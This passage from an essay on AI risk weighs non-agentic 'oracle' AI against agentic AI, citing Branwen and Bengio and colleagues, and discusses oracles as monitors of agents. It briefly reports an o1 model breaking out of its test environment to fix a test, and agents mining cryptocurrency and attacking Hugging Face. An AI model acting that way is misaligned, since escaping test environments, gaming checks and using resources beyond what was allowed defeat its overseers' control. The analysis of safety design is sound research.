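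The argument about learning seems weaker than the one about speed. Many of Branwen's examples of "actions" happen inside the computation, such as attending to one part of an input or spending longer on a hard question. An oracle can do these things without having preferences about what happens in the world. People can also run the experiments. The chemist needs only ten tests whether a robot, an assistant or a simple program chooses them, and developers can add the results to the next version's training data. This is slower than letting an agent experiment by itself, but the oracle still benefits from well-chosen data.

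Some researchers add that large models get most of their ability from predicting fixed data, so making them agents may take only a thin layer on top. Branwen partly agrees, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But if a thin layer is enough, turning an oracle into an agent takes little effort.

By 2026, companies had moved a long way toward agentic AI, as Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, says AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that self-driving cars and coding agents were already causing harm through mistakes that people couldn't check quickly enough. The agents that mined cryptocurrency at Alibaba and those that attacked Hugging Face also belonged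 to companies that had chosen to build agents. None of this measures what share of AI use is agentic.

### Losing the market and being unsafe

The claim that agents will outcompete oracles is different from the claim that nobody can build a safe oracle. People often confuse the two, answering "could we build an AI without goals?" with "somebody else will build one with goals". An oracle could be safe and still sell badly, in which case governments could pay for oracles or restrict agents. Neither policy would help if oracles tended to develop goals of their own.

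*Aren’t AIs just tools?* makes both claims. Besides the business reasons, it argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, which would matter even without any competition. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But OpenAI trained o1 partly with reinforcement learning, so the example is weak evidence about a predictor trained only on fixed data.

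Competition could still make an oracle less safe indirectly. A developer whose oracle was losing customers might train it on how well its advice worked out, which would reward it for steering events. So developers would have to stick to the training rules that keep an oracle non-agentic, even under commercial pressure.

### Working alongside agents

An oracle can be worth building even if it doesn't replace agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that a Scientist AI could help scientists, check AI agents, and support research on how to build more capable AI safely.

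Using an oracle to check an agent's actions avoids much of the delay of having a person check them. If the agent takes ten seconds to choose an action and the oracle takes one second to estimate the harm, the check adds 10% to the time, while a person who needed ten seconds would double it. A company might accept the smaller delay, especially if an insurer or a regulator required the check.

Blocking an agent's action is harder than withholding an answer, however. A car on a motorway must keep steering even if the oracle rejects its last proposal. Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs a cautious default for such cases, and the designers would have to find one for every situation the agent might meet. The oracle must also understand the agent's plans well enough to recognise the danger. If Branwen is right that agents learn faster, an oracle that can check current agents might be unable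 to check later ones.

Research depends less on matching an agent's speed. A laboratory could spend a week questioning an oracle about a proposed agent design, including how the agent might deceive its overseers. Because these questions are about how agents behave, the researchers would need a version without the public restrictions. They would also need it before other developers built and released the agents they were asking about.
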